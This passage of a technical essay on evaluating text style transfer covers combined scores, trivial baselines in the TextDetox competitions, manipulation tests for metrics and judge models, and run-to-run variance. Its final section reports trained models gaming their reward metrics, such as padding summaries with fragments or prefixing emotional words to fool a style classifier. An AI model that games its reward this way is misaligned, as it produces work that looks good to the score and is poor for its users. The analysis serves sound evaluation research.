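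- **Hybrid-Simulation** takes the three metrics that correlate best with the human ratings and tries out weights for them.
- **Hybrid-Learned** trains a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the human ratings from all the metrics. It keeps the three metrics that were most useful for the prediction and uses their importance as weights.

The best weights varied a lot. The table shows those that Hybrid-Simulation gave to content metrics. The first three metrics compare meaning, and the two edit measures count changes to the words or grammatical structure.

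| Task | BLEURT | BERTScore | Cosine similarity | Word edits | Structure edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Sentiment, Hindi | 0.20 | 0.40 | – | 0.40 | – |
| Sentiment, Bengali | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Toxicity, English | – | – | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Toxicity, Hindi | 0.40 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | – |

This supports Pang's preference for fitting a score to each dataset, although some of the variation may be noise. In English sentiment transfer, for example, the random forest's top three content metrics account for only 37% of the total importance, and the fourth is almost as important as the third.

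The gains over single metrics were mostly small. For content, Hybrid-Simulation's correlation with human ratings was 0.01 to 0.06 higher than that of the best single automatic metric in four of the five cases. In the fifth, English toxicity removal, its correlation was 0.28, while structure edits alone reached 0.48. Giving structure edits all the weight would have done better, so the search didn't find the best weights even on the data used for tuning.

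These ensembles don't determine how much weight to give style relative to content. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the overall score as an unweighted geometric mean of style, content and fluency. The table shows how closely several versions of this score followed human ratings of overall quality. It also includes a score from GPT-4, which they prompted to judge the rewrite directly.

| Task | Metrics used in earlier work | Newly applied metrics | With ensembles | GPT-4 |
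|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Sentiment, Hindi | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Sentiment, Bengali | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Toxicity, English | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Toxicity, Hindi | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The scores in the first column are lower than expected from their components. In English sentiment transfer, the style classifier had a correlation of 0.51 with ratings of style, cosine similarity had 0.54 with ratings of content, and perplexity had only 0.13 with ratings of fluency. Perplexity has no upper limit, so it can vary by a much larger factor than the other two and dominate the geometric mean of the three. Its effective weight may therefore have been very large, even though the three components were nominally weighted equally.

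Mukherjee and colleagues call their ensembles oracles because they tuned them on the same human ratings they used for testing. This probably makes the ensembles' figures too high for new data, yet GPT-4 still did better in four of the five cases. But nobody knows how a prompted judge weighs style against content. An evaluator can describe the application in the prompt, but needs human ratings from that application to check whether the description had the intended effect.

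### Setting minimum scores

With a weighted mean, a large enough gain in one score can make up for a loss in another. An evaluator can limit this by setting a minimum for one score and choosing, from the systems that meet it, the one with the highest value on the other. A minimum such as "at least 90% of the comments must pass the toxicity classifier" also has a direct meaning, which makes it easier to explain than a toxicity weight of 0.7.

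The formality scores can illustrate the choice for both applications. If the forum requires a style accuracy of at least 60, the copy fails, and STRAP beats UNMT on similarity, 72.5 to 49.1. If the forum requires at least 75, only UNMT qualifies. If the tenancy company requires a similarity of at least 70, both STRAP and the copy qualify, and STRAP has much higher style accuracy.

A badly chosen minimum can still produce a trivial winner. If the tenancy company raises its requirement to 75, the copy is the only system left. A style requirement of 95 would exclude even the human references, which score 93.3 because the classifier makes mistakes. Scoring the copy and the references first shows which minimums are realistic. Setting a minimum for both style and content prevents a copy from winning when every real system fails.

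Minimums on average scores have the same weakness as other corpus-level scores. The naive system would pass minimums of 55 for style and 35 for similarity. The evaluator can avoid this by applying the minimums to each output and reporting the share of outputs that pass all of them.

Minimums can also turn a small difference in scores into the difference between passing and failing. If a system's true style accuracy is 60% and the test set has 500 sentences, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Two equally good systems could easily score 59% and 61%, and a minimum of 60% would reject one of them, so it helps to list systems that narrowly fail.

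### Trade-off plots

Many systems have a setting that trades content for style, so a single pair of scores shows only one of their possible results. A trade-off plot shows each system at several settings, usually with style on one axis and content on the other.

Mir and colleagues made such plots for three systems on Yelp reviews. Two were autoencoders, which they trained with different weights on the part of the training loss that separates style from content. The third was Li and colleagues' delete-and-retrieve method, where they varied how readily it treats a word as a style word and removes it. In all three, content preservation and naturalness tended to fall as the change in style grew.

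In the plots, one autoencoder (ARAE) and the delete-and-retrieve method performed about equally well over the settings tested. If a paper had shown only ARAE's setting with the least change in style and delete-and-retrieve's setting with the most, readers could have concluded that the two systems were very different. The other autoencoder lost more naturalness than these two as it changed the style more.

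The same trade-off appears in Fu and colleagues' published results on titles. The table lists some versions of their systems, which differ in the size of their internal vectors.

| System and vector size | Style accuracy | Content preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 128 | 0.014 | 0.984 |
| Style-embedding, 128 | 0.275 | 0.944 |
| Style-embedding, 64 | 0.485 | 0.915 |
| Style-embedding, 32 | 0.596 | 0.896 |
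| Multi-decoder, 128 | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Multi-decoder, 64 | 0.971 | 0.844 |
| Multi-decoder, 32 | 0.992 | 0.834 |

Each row of the table has a higher style score and a lower content score than the row above it, so no version is better than another on both. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend the two systems for different needs. A user who requires a content score of at least 0.87 would choose the multi-decoder with a vector size of 128. A table showing only each system's highest style accuracy would have left that version out.

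A plot can include the trivial outputs too. On the formality data, copying the input scores 5.2 for style accuracy and 80.1 for similarity, while a random target-style sentence scores about 94.7 and 11.4. A system that mixes the two lands on the straight line between these points, so the line shows what a system can achieve without rewriting anything. UNMT and STRAP are both well above it. At UNMT's style accuracy of 78.5, the line is at a similarity of about 24, and UNMT scores 49.1. At STRAP's 67.7, the line is at about 32, and STRAP scores 72.5. Adding fluency requires a second plot, and with more than three scores the comparison becomes hard to read.

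Trade-off plots also don't produce a ranking. Someone who has to choose one system still needs a weight or a minimum score, but the plot shows what they give up with that choice.

### Leaderboards with weights set by the user

A leaderboard, a public ranking of systems on a shared test, usually applies one formula for everyone. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that no ranking can satisfy all users because users value different things, and they think rankings affect what people build. Suppose a simple model reaches 81% accuracy and the best model reaches 92%. A small, fast model with 85% could be the best choice for many users, but a leaderboard that ranks only by accuracy gives developers little reason to build it.

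Their remedy is to publish all the relevant measurements and let users set the weights, with the ranking updating to match. Ideally, users could also filter out models that don't meet a requirement, such as a maximum size. This combines weights with the minimums described above.

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a leaderboard of this kind for four tasks, including question answering and hate speech detection. Developers submitted their models instead of their results, and the platform ran every model on the same data and kind of hardware. It then combined accuracy or another measure of performance with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness in a score called the Dynascore. Performance had half the weight by default, and the other four shared the rest. The people responsible for each task could change the defaults, and any visitor could set other weights and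 see the new ranking immediately.

The default ranking gives everyone a common comparison, and users with special needs can choose different weights. A developer can still search for weights that put a particular model first, but readers can compare that ranking with the default.

User-set weights can also let trivial systems win. Ma and colleagues mention a classifier that always gives the same answer, which is very fast and needs little memory but is very inaccurate. Because its answer never changes, it would also get perfect scores for fairness and robustness on their platform, which measures both by checking whether small changes to the input, such as replacing *he* with *they* or adding a typing error, change the prediction.

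In a plain weighted average with the default weights, this classifier could score about 0.75 on a task with two equally common answers, because it would get 0.5 on accuracy and nearly 1 on the other four measures. A model with 90% accuracy would need to average 0.6 on those four measures to match it. The Dynascore also estimates how much performance users would trade for gains on the other measures. But a user who moves enough weight away from performance will favour the constant classifier under any formula of this type, unless they also set a minimum accuracy that excludes it.

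Some newer leaderboards offer separate rankings for different groups or tasks. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes rankings by region, profession and age group, based on votes from people in more than 100 countries. According to NVIDIA, LMArena's Prompt-to-Leaderboard ranks models for particular prompts and can pick the best one within a user's budget. Users don't have to choose weights for such rankings, but they can't see how voters balanced accuracy against style or length.

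For style transfer, a leaderboard with adjustable weights would need to store the scores of each output. With only the averages, a user could reweight a corpus-level mean but couldn't calculate J or the share of outputs that meet a set of minimum scores.

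## Testing a combined score before relying on it

A combined score can have a strict formula and sensible weights and still rank a copy above a real rewrite. An evaluator can check for this by scoring trivial systems, comparing the score with human ratings, deliberately altering texts, and retraining the systems. It makes sense to run the checks in this order because scoring trivial systems takes almost no effort and retraining takes the most.

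### Scoring trivial systems beside real ones

In the TextDetox competitions, teams rewrite toxic sentences to remove the toxicity but keep the content. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a nine-language round in which the organisers scored some very simple systems alongside the teams' entries. One, Duplicate, returns its source unchanged. Another, Delete, removes every word on a list of toxic words. The lists range from 133 entries for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian.

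The automatic ranking used J, which multiplies the style, content and fluency scores for each output. Style was a classifier's probability that the output is non-toxic, and content was the embedding similarity between output and source. The organisers used ChrF in place of a fluency score. ChrF measures how many short runs of characters the output shares with a human reference.

Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, describe the next round, which had 15 languages and changed all three parts of J:

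- The toxicity part is 0 if the classifier rates the output as more toxic than its source, and 1 if it rates the output as less toxic than the reference. In between, it depends on the classifier's probability.
- The similarity part is a weighted sum of the output's similarity to the source and to the reference. Protasov and colleagues give the weights as 0.4 for the source and 0.6 for the reference.
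- The fluency part comes from XCOMET-lite, a neural metric for translation that takes the source, the output and the reference as input.

The 2025 round had a second ranking by a judge model instead of human raters. The organisers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on human ratings from earlier competitions to judge toxicity and content, and kept XCOMET-lite for fluency.

The table shows average J values, with places among the ranked systems in brackets. The 2024 places come from PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024).

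| Ranking | Human references | Best system | Delete | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, automatic | 0.608 | 0.523 | 0.302 (24th of 35) | 0.126 (35th) |
| 2024, human raters | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.560 (12th of 20) | not rated |
| 2025, automatic, same nine languages | 0.854 | 0.685 | 0.536 (18th of 20) | 0.475 (20th) |
| 2025, judge model, same nine languages | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.558 (18th of 20) | 0.432 (20th) |
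| 2025, automatic, six new languages | 0.847 | 0.643 | 0.510 (15th of 20) | 0.482 (18th) |
| 2025, judge model, six new languages | 0.783 | 0.722 | 0.525 (18th of 20) | 0.429 (19th) |

Duplicate came last in both automatic rankings on the original nine languages, but its score rose from 0.126 to 0.475, or from 21% to 56% of the human references' score.

The toxicity part probably explains most of the rise. A copy is as toxic as its source, so the penalty for added toxicity never applies to it. In all 15 languages, copies scored at least 0.516 on this part, although their style hadn't changed.

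The new similarity part also treats copies generously. If the source and the reference have a cosine similarity of $c$, then

$$\text{copy: } 0.4 + 0.6c \qquad \text{reference: } 0.4c + 0.6$$

The reference leads the copy by only $0.2(1-c)$. In English, $c$ is 0.82, so the copy scores 0.892 and the reference scores 0.928. The 2024 version gave the copy 1 and the reference 0.82, so the revision corrects their order. But a good rewrite with a cosine of 0.85 to both the original and the reference scores only 0.85, which is still below the copy. No system scored higher than the copy on similarity in any of the 15 languages.

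Averages over languages can hide a failure in one of them. In Amharic, Duplicate, which returns the input unchanged, had an automatic J of 0.461, while the team with the highest overall average had 0.446. One real entry exactly matches Duplicate's Amharic figures on every part of both rankings, so that team apparently sent the sentences back unchanged and beat the overall winner on automatic J in that language. The judge model reversed the order, giving Duplicate 0.380 and the winner 0.614.

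Scoring the human references can expose a different kind of error. In Hebrew, the judge model rated only 58% of the references as keeping the meaning of their sources, and it ranked 11 systems above them. Dementieva and colleagues interpret results like this as a sign of how good modern systems have become. Judge error seems at least as likely an explanation, since the model's training data contained no Hebrew.

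### When a deletion rule beats trained systems

In the 2024 human ranking, Delete finished ahead of four teams that had entered all nine languages. It also beat the organisers' trained baseline, which they had fine-tuned from the multilingual model mT5 on 400 sentence pairs per language. Delete averaged 0.560 to mT5's 0.541 and scored higher in six of the nine languages.

This is partly because deletion is often a reasonable answer in this competition, whose organisers chose sentences with explicitly rude words and otherwise neutral content. In one of PAN's examples, a person detoxified a rude demand to delete a page by dropping the rude half. Unlike copying a sentence unchanged, deleting its rude words is a real, if crude, attempt at the task, so a decent score for Delete can mean that many of the test sentences are easy.

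The trained baseline, mT5, also lost a lot of content. In Ukrainian, human raters found that 48% of its outputs kept the meaning, compared with 87% of Delete's. With 100 sentences per system, that gap is far too large to be chance.

But the result also depends on how the organisers turned ratings into numbers. Raters chose whether the source or the output was more toxic, or neither. The output got 1 for the source, 0 for the output, and 0.5 for neither. An exact copy of the source should therefore get 0.5 for toxicity. It should also get 1 for content and 1 for fluency, because an output got full marks for fluency if it was at least as fluent as its source. Its joint score would be 0.5, close to Delete's 0.560 and above mT5's 0.399 in Russian.

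Subtracting this floor changes the result. If $t$ is the average toxicity score, $2t - 1$ gives 0 to a system that changes nothing and 1 to one that always reduces toxicity. The published human joint scores are the product of the three average ratings, so a reader can easily recalculate them with $2t - 1$ in place of $t$.

| | Delete, published | mT5, published | Delete, rescaled | mT5, rescaled |
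|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.470 | 0.677 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Ukrainian | 0.598 | 0.416 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Russian | 0.491 | 0.399 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Amharic | 0.629 | 0.608 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Average of nine languages | 0.560 | 0.541 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

After rescaling, mT5 beats Delete in all nine languages. The new scale is harsh where raters thought neither text was toxic, because it scores that the same as a failure. Even so, Delete's lead depended on half marks for outputs that left toxicity unchanged. Human ratings also need a test with trivial outputs, and the organisers would probably have noticed the problem if they had included Duplicate in the human evaluation.

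The recalculation also shows that the human ranking multiplied corpus-level averages, although Dementieva and colleagues describe its formula as the same as the automatic one. A system that mixed copies with unrelated polite sentences would therefore have had the same advantage as under any score that multiplies averages.

Some teams submit simple rules. One 2024 entry has the same automatic scores as Delete in five languages and finished 15th of 35, ahead of mT5. Without Delete in the table, readers could not have known that a word list could produce those scores.

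### Comparing the score with human ratings

If the trivial systems score low enough, the next step is to check whether the score matches human judgments of real outputs. Evaluators usually measure this with a correlation across systems or across individual outputs.

Across systems, the 2024 automatic score seems to agree well with human scores. Eighteen systems, including three baselines, have both scores for all nine languages. The rank correlation between their average automatic and average human scores, calculated from the published tables, is about 0.89.

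For English alone, the same calculation on 20 systems gives only 0.15. Human raters scored Team cake, which used a commercial chatbot, highest, at 0.907, and Delete lowest, at 0.470. But Delete had the higher automatic score, 0.447 to Team cake's 0.408. Team cake's rewrites removed more toxicity but also changed more words, so they were less similar to both the source and the reference.

The two correlations can differ this much because some systems worked badly in several languages and had low averages on both scores. That makes the overall rankings agree even if the score can't separate the better systems within a language. Someone choosing an English system should therefore check the English correlation.

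#### The nine-language study

Protasov and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of 16,600 individual outputs from the 2024 competition. They tested the 2024 joint score, the revised score, and a version of the revised score without the similarity part, since XCOMET-lite already compares meaning. The 2024 score had the lowest correlation with human ratings in every language. The table shows which version did best and some results for the separate parts.

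| Language | Best joint score | ChrF's correlation with fluency near zero | Source similarity the best content score | Revised toxicity score better than the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Revised | no | yes | yes |
| Arabic | Revised | yes | yes | yes |
| Chinese | Revised, without similarity | yes | yes | yes |
| English | Revised, without similarity | yes | no | no |
| German | Revised | yes | yes | yes |
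| Hindi | Revised | no | yes | yes |
| Russian | Revised | no | no | yes |
| Spanish | Revised, without similarity | no | no | yes |
| Ukrainian | Revised, without similarity | yes | no | yes |

The revised score is clearly better on this test. Replacing ChrF seems to be one of the main reasons, since ChrF was almost unrelated to human fluency ratings in five languages. It gives a low score to a fluent rewrite that uses different words from the reference.

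The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 have less support. Protasov and colleagues gave the reference more weight because a successful rewrite may need to move away from toxic wording. But in five languages, similarity to the source alone agreed best with human ratings of content.

The raters may have preferred outputs that stayed close to the source, even when a freer paraphrase had the same meaning. If so, a metric that rewards closeness to the source would correlate well with their ratings for the wrong reason. Source similarity scores copying above good paraphrase, even in the languages where it correlates best with the ratings.

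The study also couldn't show how much the revised score overrates copies, because nobody had rated Duplicate. Nor does correlation with human ratings depend on a score's lowest value. Adding 0.3 to every score would leave the correlation unchanged, but an output that deserved 0 would now get 0.3. Human ratings therefore can't replace the first check.

Results can also change with the data, even within one language. On the Russian outputs from 2024, most language-model judges agreed with human toxicity ratings much better than the revised toxicity score did. On outputs from a 2022 Russian competition, the revised score did better than both language models that Protasov and colleagues tested there.

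### Why a high correlation can mislead

A metric can correlate with ratings of content without measuring content. In one formality dataset that Pauli and colleagues examined, human ratings of fluency and content correlated at 0.705, because good systems tended to do well on both. Suppose a fluency metric has a correlation of 0.8 with fluency ratings and is related to content only through fluency. Its correlation with content ratings would still be $0.8 \times 0.705 \approx 0.56$. BLEU against the source had an average correlation of 0.57 with content ratings over five datasets, so the fluency metric would score almost as high without using the source.

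Ratings of style and content can also be negatively correlated. In one sentiment dataset the correlation was −0.34, so outputs with a stronger change of style tended to preserve less content. A metric that only penalises change would agree with the content ratings in that dataset.

Pauli and colleagues designed their test set to separate these effects. It includes free rewrites that keep the content and close rewrites that contain an error. The errors replace or swap a fact, leave one out, or add something that the source doesn't support.

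Of the 500 samples, 100 were written by hand, half for changing sentiment and half for removing toxicity. GPT-4o mini generated the other 400, for tasks such as making headlines catchier and emails more polite. Three people rated every sample for style and content from 1 to 5. Their content ratings agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.768, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the errors were clear to human readers.

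The table shows each metric's average correlation with human content ratings on three kinds of text. All the metrics compare the output with the source.

| Metric | Outputs of existing systems | Human-written rewrites | Constructed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
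| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Prompted Llama 3 70B | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

An evaluator who used only the first column would choose BERTScore over the language model, but the language model does much better on the constructed test set. On that set's sentiment samples, BLEU's correlation was −0.82, so it almost always scored the output with the error higher.

The reference-based versions didn't solve the problem. On the sentiment samples, the correlation was −0.50 for BLEU against a reference and about zero for BERTScore against a reference. A bold rewrite can be as far from any one reference as it is from the source.

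An evaluator can build a small version of this test for a new task. Each source needs two rewrites, one that is freely worded but accurate and one that stays close to the source but contains an error. The test measures how often the accurate rewrite scores higher. Guessing would give 50%, and with 50 pairs the standard error is about seven percentage points, so 50 pairs are enough to detect a metric that usually scores the inaccurate rewrite higher.

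### Altering texts on purpose

Pauli and colleagues' test needs new rewrites and human ratings. An evaluator can get similar information with less work by altering existing outputs in ways that have a known effect on quality. A degradation test makes an output worse and checks that its score falls, while a manipulation test changes an output without improving it and checks that its score doesn't rise.

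The table gives some alterations that suit style transfer.

| Alteration | Type of test | What a good score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a name or number with a different one | Degradation | Content falls |
| Delete a clause that contains a fact | Degradation | Content falls |
| Use the output for a different source | Degradation | Content falls to its floor |
| Restore the source's original wording | Degradation | Style falls |
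| Put a typical word of the target style in front | Manipulation | Nothing rises much |
| Add a general remark that fits any text | Manipulation | Nothing rises |
| Have a language model reword the output without seeing the source | Manipulation | Content doesn't rise |

For each alteration, the evaluator rescores a sample of outputs and records how often the score moves the wrong way and by how much on average. The average change is easiest to interpret when compared with the score gap between real systems. If adding *Doctors say* raises J by 0.05 and the two best systems differ by 0.02, the ranking of those systems isn't reliable.

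The separate scores need checking as well as the combined score. Restoring the source's wording should lower the style score and may correctly raise the content preservation score, but the test fails if the combined score rises.

#### Judge models

Judge models can pass tests with degraded content but fail manipulation tests. The prompted Llama 3 model in Pauli and colleagues' comparison was very good at detecting planted errors, so it would probably do well on degraded content. Judge models have often failed manipulation tests, though. Some preferred answers that were longer or had markdown formatting but contained nothing new.

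The TextDetox judge correctly rated copies as almost exactly equal to their sources in toxicity and identical in meaning in all 15 languages. Copies still averaged 0.43 on the joint score, because a tie in toxicity counted as 0.5. An evaluator who tests only the judge would miss this, so the final score needs to be tested as well.

Judges also need a separate test for each property. None of the models that the TextDetox organisers tried without fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.35 with human fluency ratings in any language. They tried fine-tuning too, but 11,295 of the 12,279 training examples had the positive label, and the resulting models gave that label to everything. On a test set with the same imbalance, such a model would be 92% accurate. A degradation test would expose it, because scrambling the words wouldn't change the label.

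#### Mutual information

Some metrics have a theoretical reason to resist manipulation. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a source $S$ and an output $O$, it is

$$I(S;O) = \sum_{s,o} p(s,o)\,\log\frac{p(s,o)}{p(s)\,p(o)}$$

It is zero if the output is independent of the source, and it grows as the source becomes easier to identify from the output.

Suppose a review is about tuna, salmon, beef or lamb, each with probability 1/4. An output that names the right dish carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits about the source. If the system writes only *fish* or *meat*, the output carries 1 bit, and if the system always writes *food*, the output carries 0 bits.

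The data-processing inequality guarantees that altering an output can't add information about the source. Let $O'$ be a version of $O$ that someone produced without looking at $S$. The information that $O$ and $O'$ together carry about $S$ can be split in two ways:

$$I(S;O) + I(S;O' \mid O) = I(S;O') + I(S;O \mid O')$$

The second term on the left is zero, because $O'$ reveals nothing about the source that isn't already in $O$. The second term on the right can't be negative. Therefore

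$$I(S;O') \le I(S;O)$$

Rewording an output, lengthening it or adding style words can't raise its mutual information with the source. Degrading the output can lower it, for example by replacing *tuna* with *food*. Both kinds of test check for this behaviour. An unrelated output scores zero, so there is no high baseline to subtract.

The guarantee applies to the true mutual information, which nobody can compute for real text. A practical metric has to estimate it, for example with a language model that assigns probabilities $q$:

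$$\text{score}(s,o) = \log q(s \mid o) - \log q(s)$$

If the model gives the source a log-probability of −60 on its own and −22 given the output, the score is 38. The estimate is the average score over many source-output pairs. But the inequality doesn't cover the language model's errors. If a rewording makes the output easier for the model to use, the estimate can rise without any increase in information, so metrics of this kind still need manipulation tests.

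Mutual information also can't replace a style score. A copy carries all the information in its source, so no output can score higher. Comparing the output with a reference instead of the source doesn't help, because an output generated from the source alone can't carry more information about the reference than the source does. A copy therefore still gets the highest possible score. Even an output in a secret code would get that score if someone with the key could recover the source from it.

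Pauli and colleagues tested a related metric that also uses a language model's probabilities. It gives the model the source with three different instructions: rewrite it in the target style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For each token of the output, the metric takes the highest of the three probabilities, and then it averages the logarithms:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\max\big(p_i^{\text{style}},\ p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\ p_i^{\text{repeat}}\big)$$

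A token lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three instructions. In the headline about China's president, *enjoys* is plausible as a positive rewrite and *President* is plausible as a repetition, but *first lady* is implausible under all three.

With a model of 8 billion parameters, this metric had a correlation of 0.57 on the constructed test set, much higher than the similarity metrics but below the 0.82 of the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Its correlation was close to zero on the sentiment samples. Unlike an estimate of mutual information, it doesn't subtract the probability that the output would have without the source, so a string of very common words could score somewhat higher just because it is predictable.

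### Measuring variation between runs

A score can pass all these tests and still give an unreliable ranking if systems change from one training run to the next. Tikhonov and colleagues found that retraining the same style transfer model could change its BLEU by up to 8 points, which is more than many published improvements. They recommend reporting error margins over several runs.

Suppose a team trains two systems five times each and gets these BLEU scores:

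| System | Five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 17, 19, 20, 22, 24 | 20.4 | 2.7 |
| New | 19, 21, 22, 24, 25 | 22.2 | 2.4 |

The means differ by 1.8 points. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.7^2}{5} + \frac{2.4^2}{5}} \approx 1.6$$

so the data are compatible with no real improvement. A paper that compared the new system's best run with the old system's worst would report a gain of 8 points. Even without any such intention, a team that runs an older system once and its own many times, keeping the best version, will tend to find an improvement.

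The evaluator should compute the combined score for each run before averaging over runs. If one run has a style score of 0.9 and a content score of 0.3, and another has the reverse, the geometric mean is 0.52 for each. Averaging the style and content scores over the runs first gives 0.6 for both, and therefore a combined score of 0.6, which is higher than either run's score.

Besides retraining, inconsistent scoring by the judge model can cause error, and the 2025 competition happened to test this. One team reports using the organisers' trained baseline for most languages, and its automatic scores match the baseline's to three decimals in all nine original languages, so the outputs were almost certainly the same. The judge model still gave the two entries different scores, 0.818 and 0.809 in Russian and 0.759 and 0.751 in Hindi. The differences cancelled out over the nine languages, and both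 entries averaged 0.768. Three other teams also averaged 0.768, and the next one scored 0.765, so the order of these six entries means very little.

Differences in the automatic ranking can be even smaller. The top two teams scored 0.6852 and 0.6850 on 5,400 sentences. If the scores of individual outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of each average is $0.3/\sqrt{5400} \approx 0.004$, about 20 times the gap between the teams. Comparing the teams sentence by sentence would give a smaller error, but probably not small enough to separate them.

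Teams that prompt a large language model instead of training one can repeat the experiment with different random samples and differently worded instructions. Pauli and colleagues did this for their language-model metrics. The scores varied most on the tasks where they correlated least with human ratings, but none of the variations changed the researchers' conclusions about which metrics worked.

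## Training a system on the score

These checks use existing outputs. If a trick appears in one output out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, and the score will still appear to correlate well with human ratings. Training a system on the score changes how often the trick appears. If the trick scores higher than an ordinary output, each round of training makes it more likely, and it can eventually appear in most outputs.

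A score that agrees well with people can therefore be a bad choice for training. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, language-model judges correlated best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation. A team that chose its training reward by correlation alone would have chosen a language-model judge despite that weakness.

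### One round of training

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used the overlap score ROUGE-L to train a system that summarises news articles. They started with a model that had learned to predict the words of human-written summaries. Each round of training then had three steps:

1. The model writes two summaries of an article. For one, it draws each word at random according to its own probabilities. For the other, it always takes the most probable word.
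2. A program computes the ROUGE-L of both against the human-written summary.
3. If the random summary has the higher score, training makes its words more probable. If it has the lower score, training makes them less probable.

The loss that training minimises is

$$L_{\text{reward}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the article, $y^s$ the random summary, $\hat{y}$ the most probable one and $r$ the reward. If the random summary scores 0.45 and the other 0.40, the factor in front is −0.05, so the loss falls when the log-probability of the random summary rises.

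The formula gives every word of the random summary the same weight. If a stray word at the end gives that summary the higher score, training makes the stray word more probable along with the rest. Grammar and factual accuracy affect the loss only through their effect on ROUGE-L.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues compared three versions of their system on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For 100 of these articles, five people rated each summary on a scale from 1 to 10.

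| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on the reward had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and the worst human ratings. Its summaries tended to end in fragments. For an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, it wrote *Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races.* and, later, *In. . . And. .* This summary had a ROUGE-1 of 50.0, compared with 44.0 for the summary from the version trained on both objectives and 41.6 for the one from the version trained only on word prediction.

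The fragments make sense as padding, which can raise the score when F1 is low. At an F1 of about 0.4, an extra word is likely to help if it has more than a 20% chance of matching, and a name or number from the article can easily reach that. Changing the reward to ROUGE-2 didn't help, because the summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

The third version combined the two objectives:

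$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{reward}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{words}}$$

Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9984. The weights also correct for the different sizes of the two losses, so word prediction may matter more than its very small weight suggests. The mixed version scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 and almost three points higher on readability. On New York Times articles, it scored only 0.2 points lower on ROUGE-1.

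Word prediction made the summaries readable but not necessarily true. The mixed version's summary of the same article described Button as a teammate *in the 11 races in Bahrain*, but the 11 races came from a comparison between two other drivers.

### Style transfer trained on several rewards

In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (Liu, Neubig and Wieting, 2020), the reward was a weighted sum of four scores:

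- the log-probability that a style classifier gives to the target style
- the embedding similarity between output and source, reduced if their lengths differ
- the amount by which the output's perplexity is lower than the source's
- the verdict of a discriminator, a second network that learns during training to tell the system's outputs from real sentences.

When the researchers left out the last two and trained on Yelp reviews, the model learned to put one strongly emotional word in front of the source and change little else, a version of the *doctors* trick. To measure the effect, they deleted the first word of every output and reran the style classifier.

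| Model | Style accuracy | Same, without first word | Perplexity | BLEU against references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on rewards | 91.7 | – | 392 | 18.7 |
| Without fluency and discriminator rewards | 95.2 | 58.4 | 353 | 20.7 |
| All four rewards | 94.2 | 88.2 | 292 | 20.7 |

The model that used the trick scored higher than the starting model on style, fluency and content, so an ordinary results table would have made it look like an improvement.

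Liu and colleagues credit much of the repair to the discriminator, because perplexity alone was not sensitive enough to a single odd word. Unlike a fixed fluency score, a discriminator learns from the system's latest outputs, so it can detect new patterns in them as they develop.

The trick was also more common when the content reward was BLEU against the source instead of embedding similarity. For example, the model trained with BLEU wrote *great this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress*, while the model trained with similarity wrote *this was my best stop in looking for a wedding dress*. Adding a word at the front leaves every run of source words intact, so the first output has a BLEU of 91.2 and the second 64.8. The first output also has the higher embedding similarity, 95.2 against 81.9, so the similarity reward made the trick less common but still rewarded it.

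On Amazon reviews, the model exploited the link between products and ratings that Li and colleagues had noticed. The word *game* occurred 7,548 times in negative training reviews and 58 times in positive ones. When Liu and colleagues kept the style classifier fixed, the model used *game* 291 times when rewriting 500 positive reviews, and style accuracy was 83.2%. In one review, it changed beef bolognese made in the oven to beef bolognese made *in the game*. Updating the classifier during training reduced the count to 26 and style accuracy to 62.2%.

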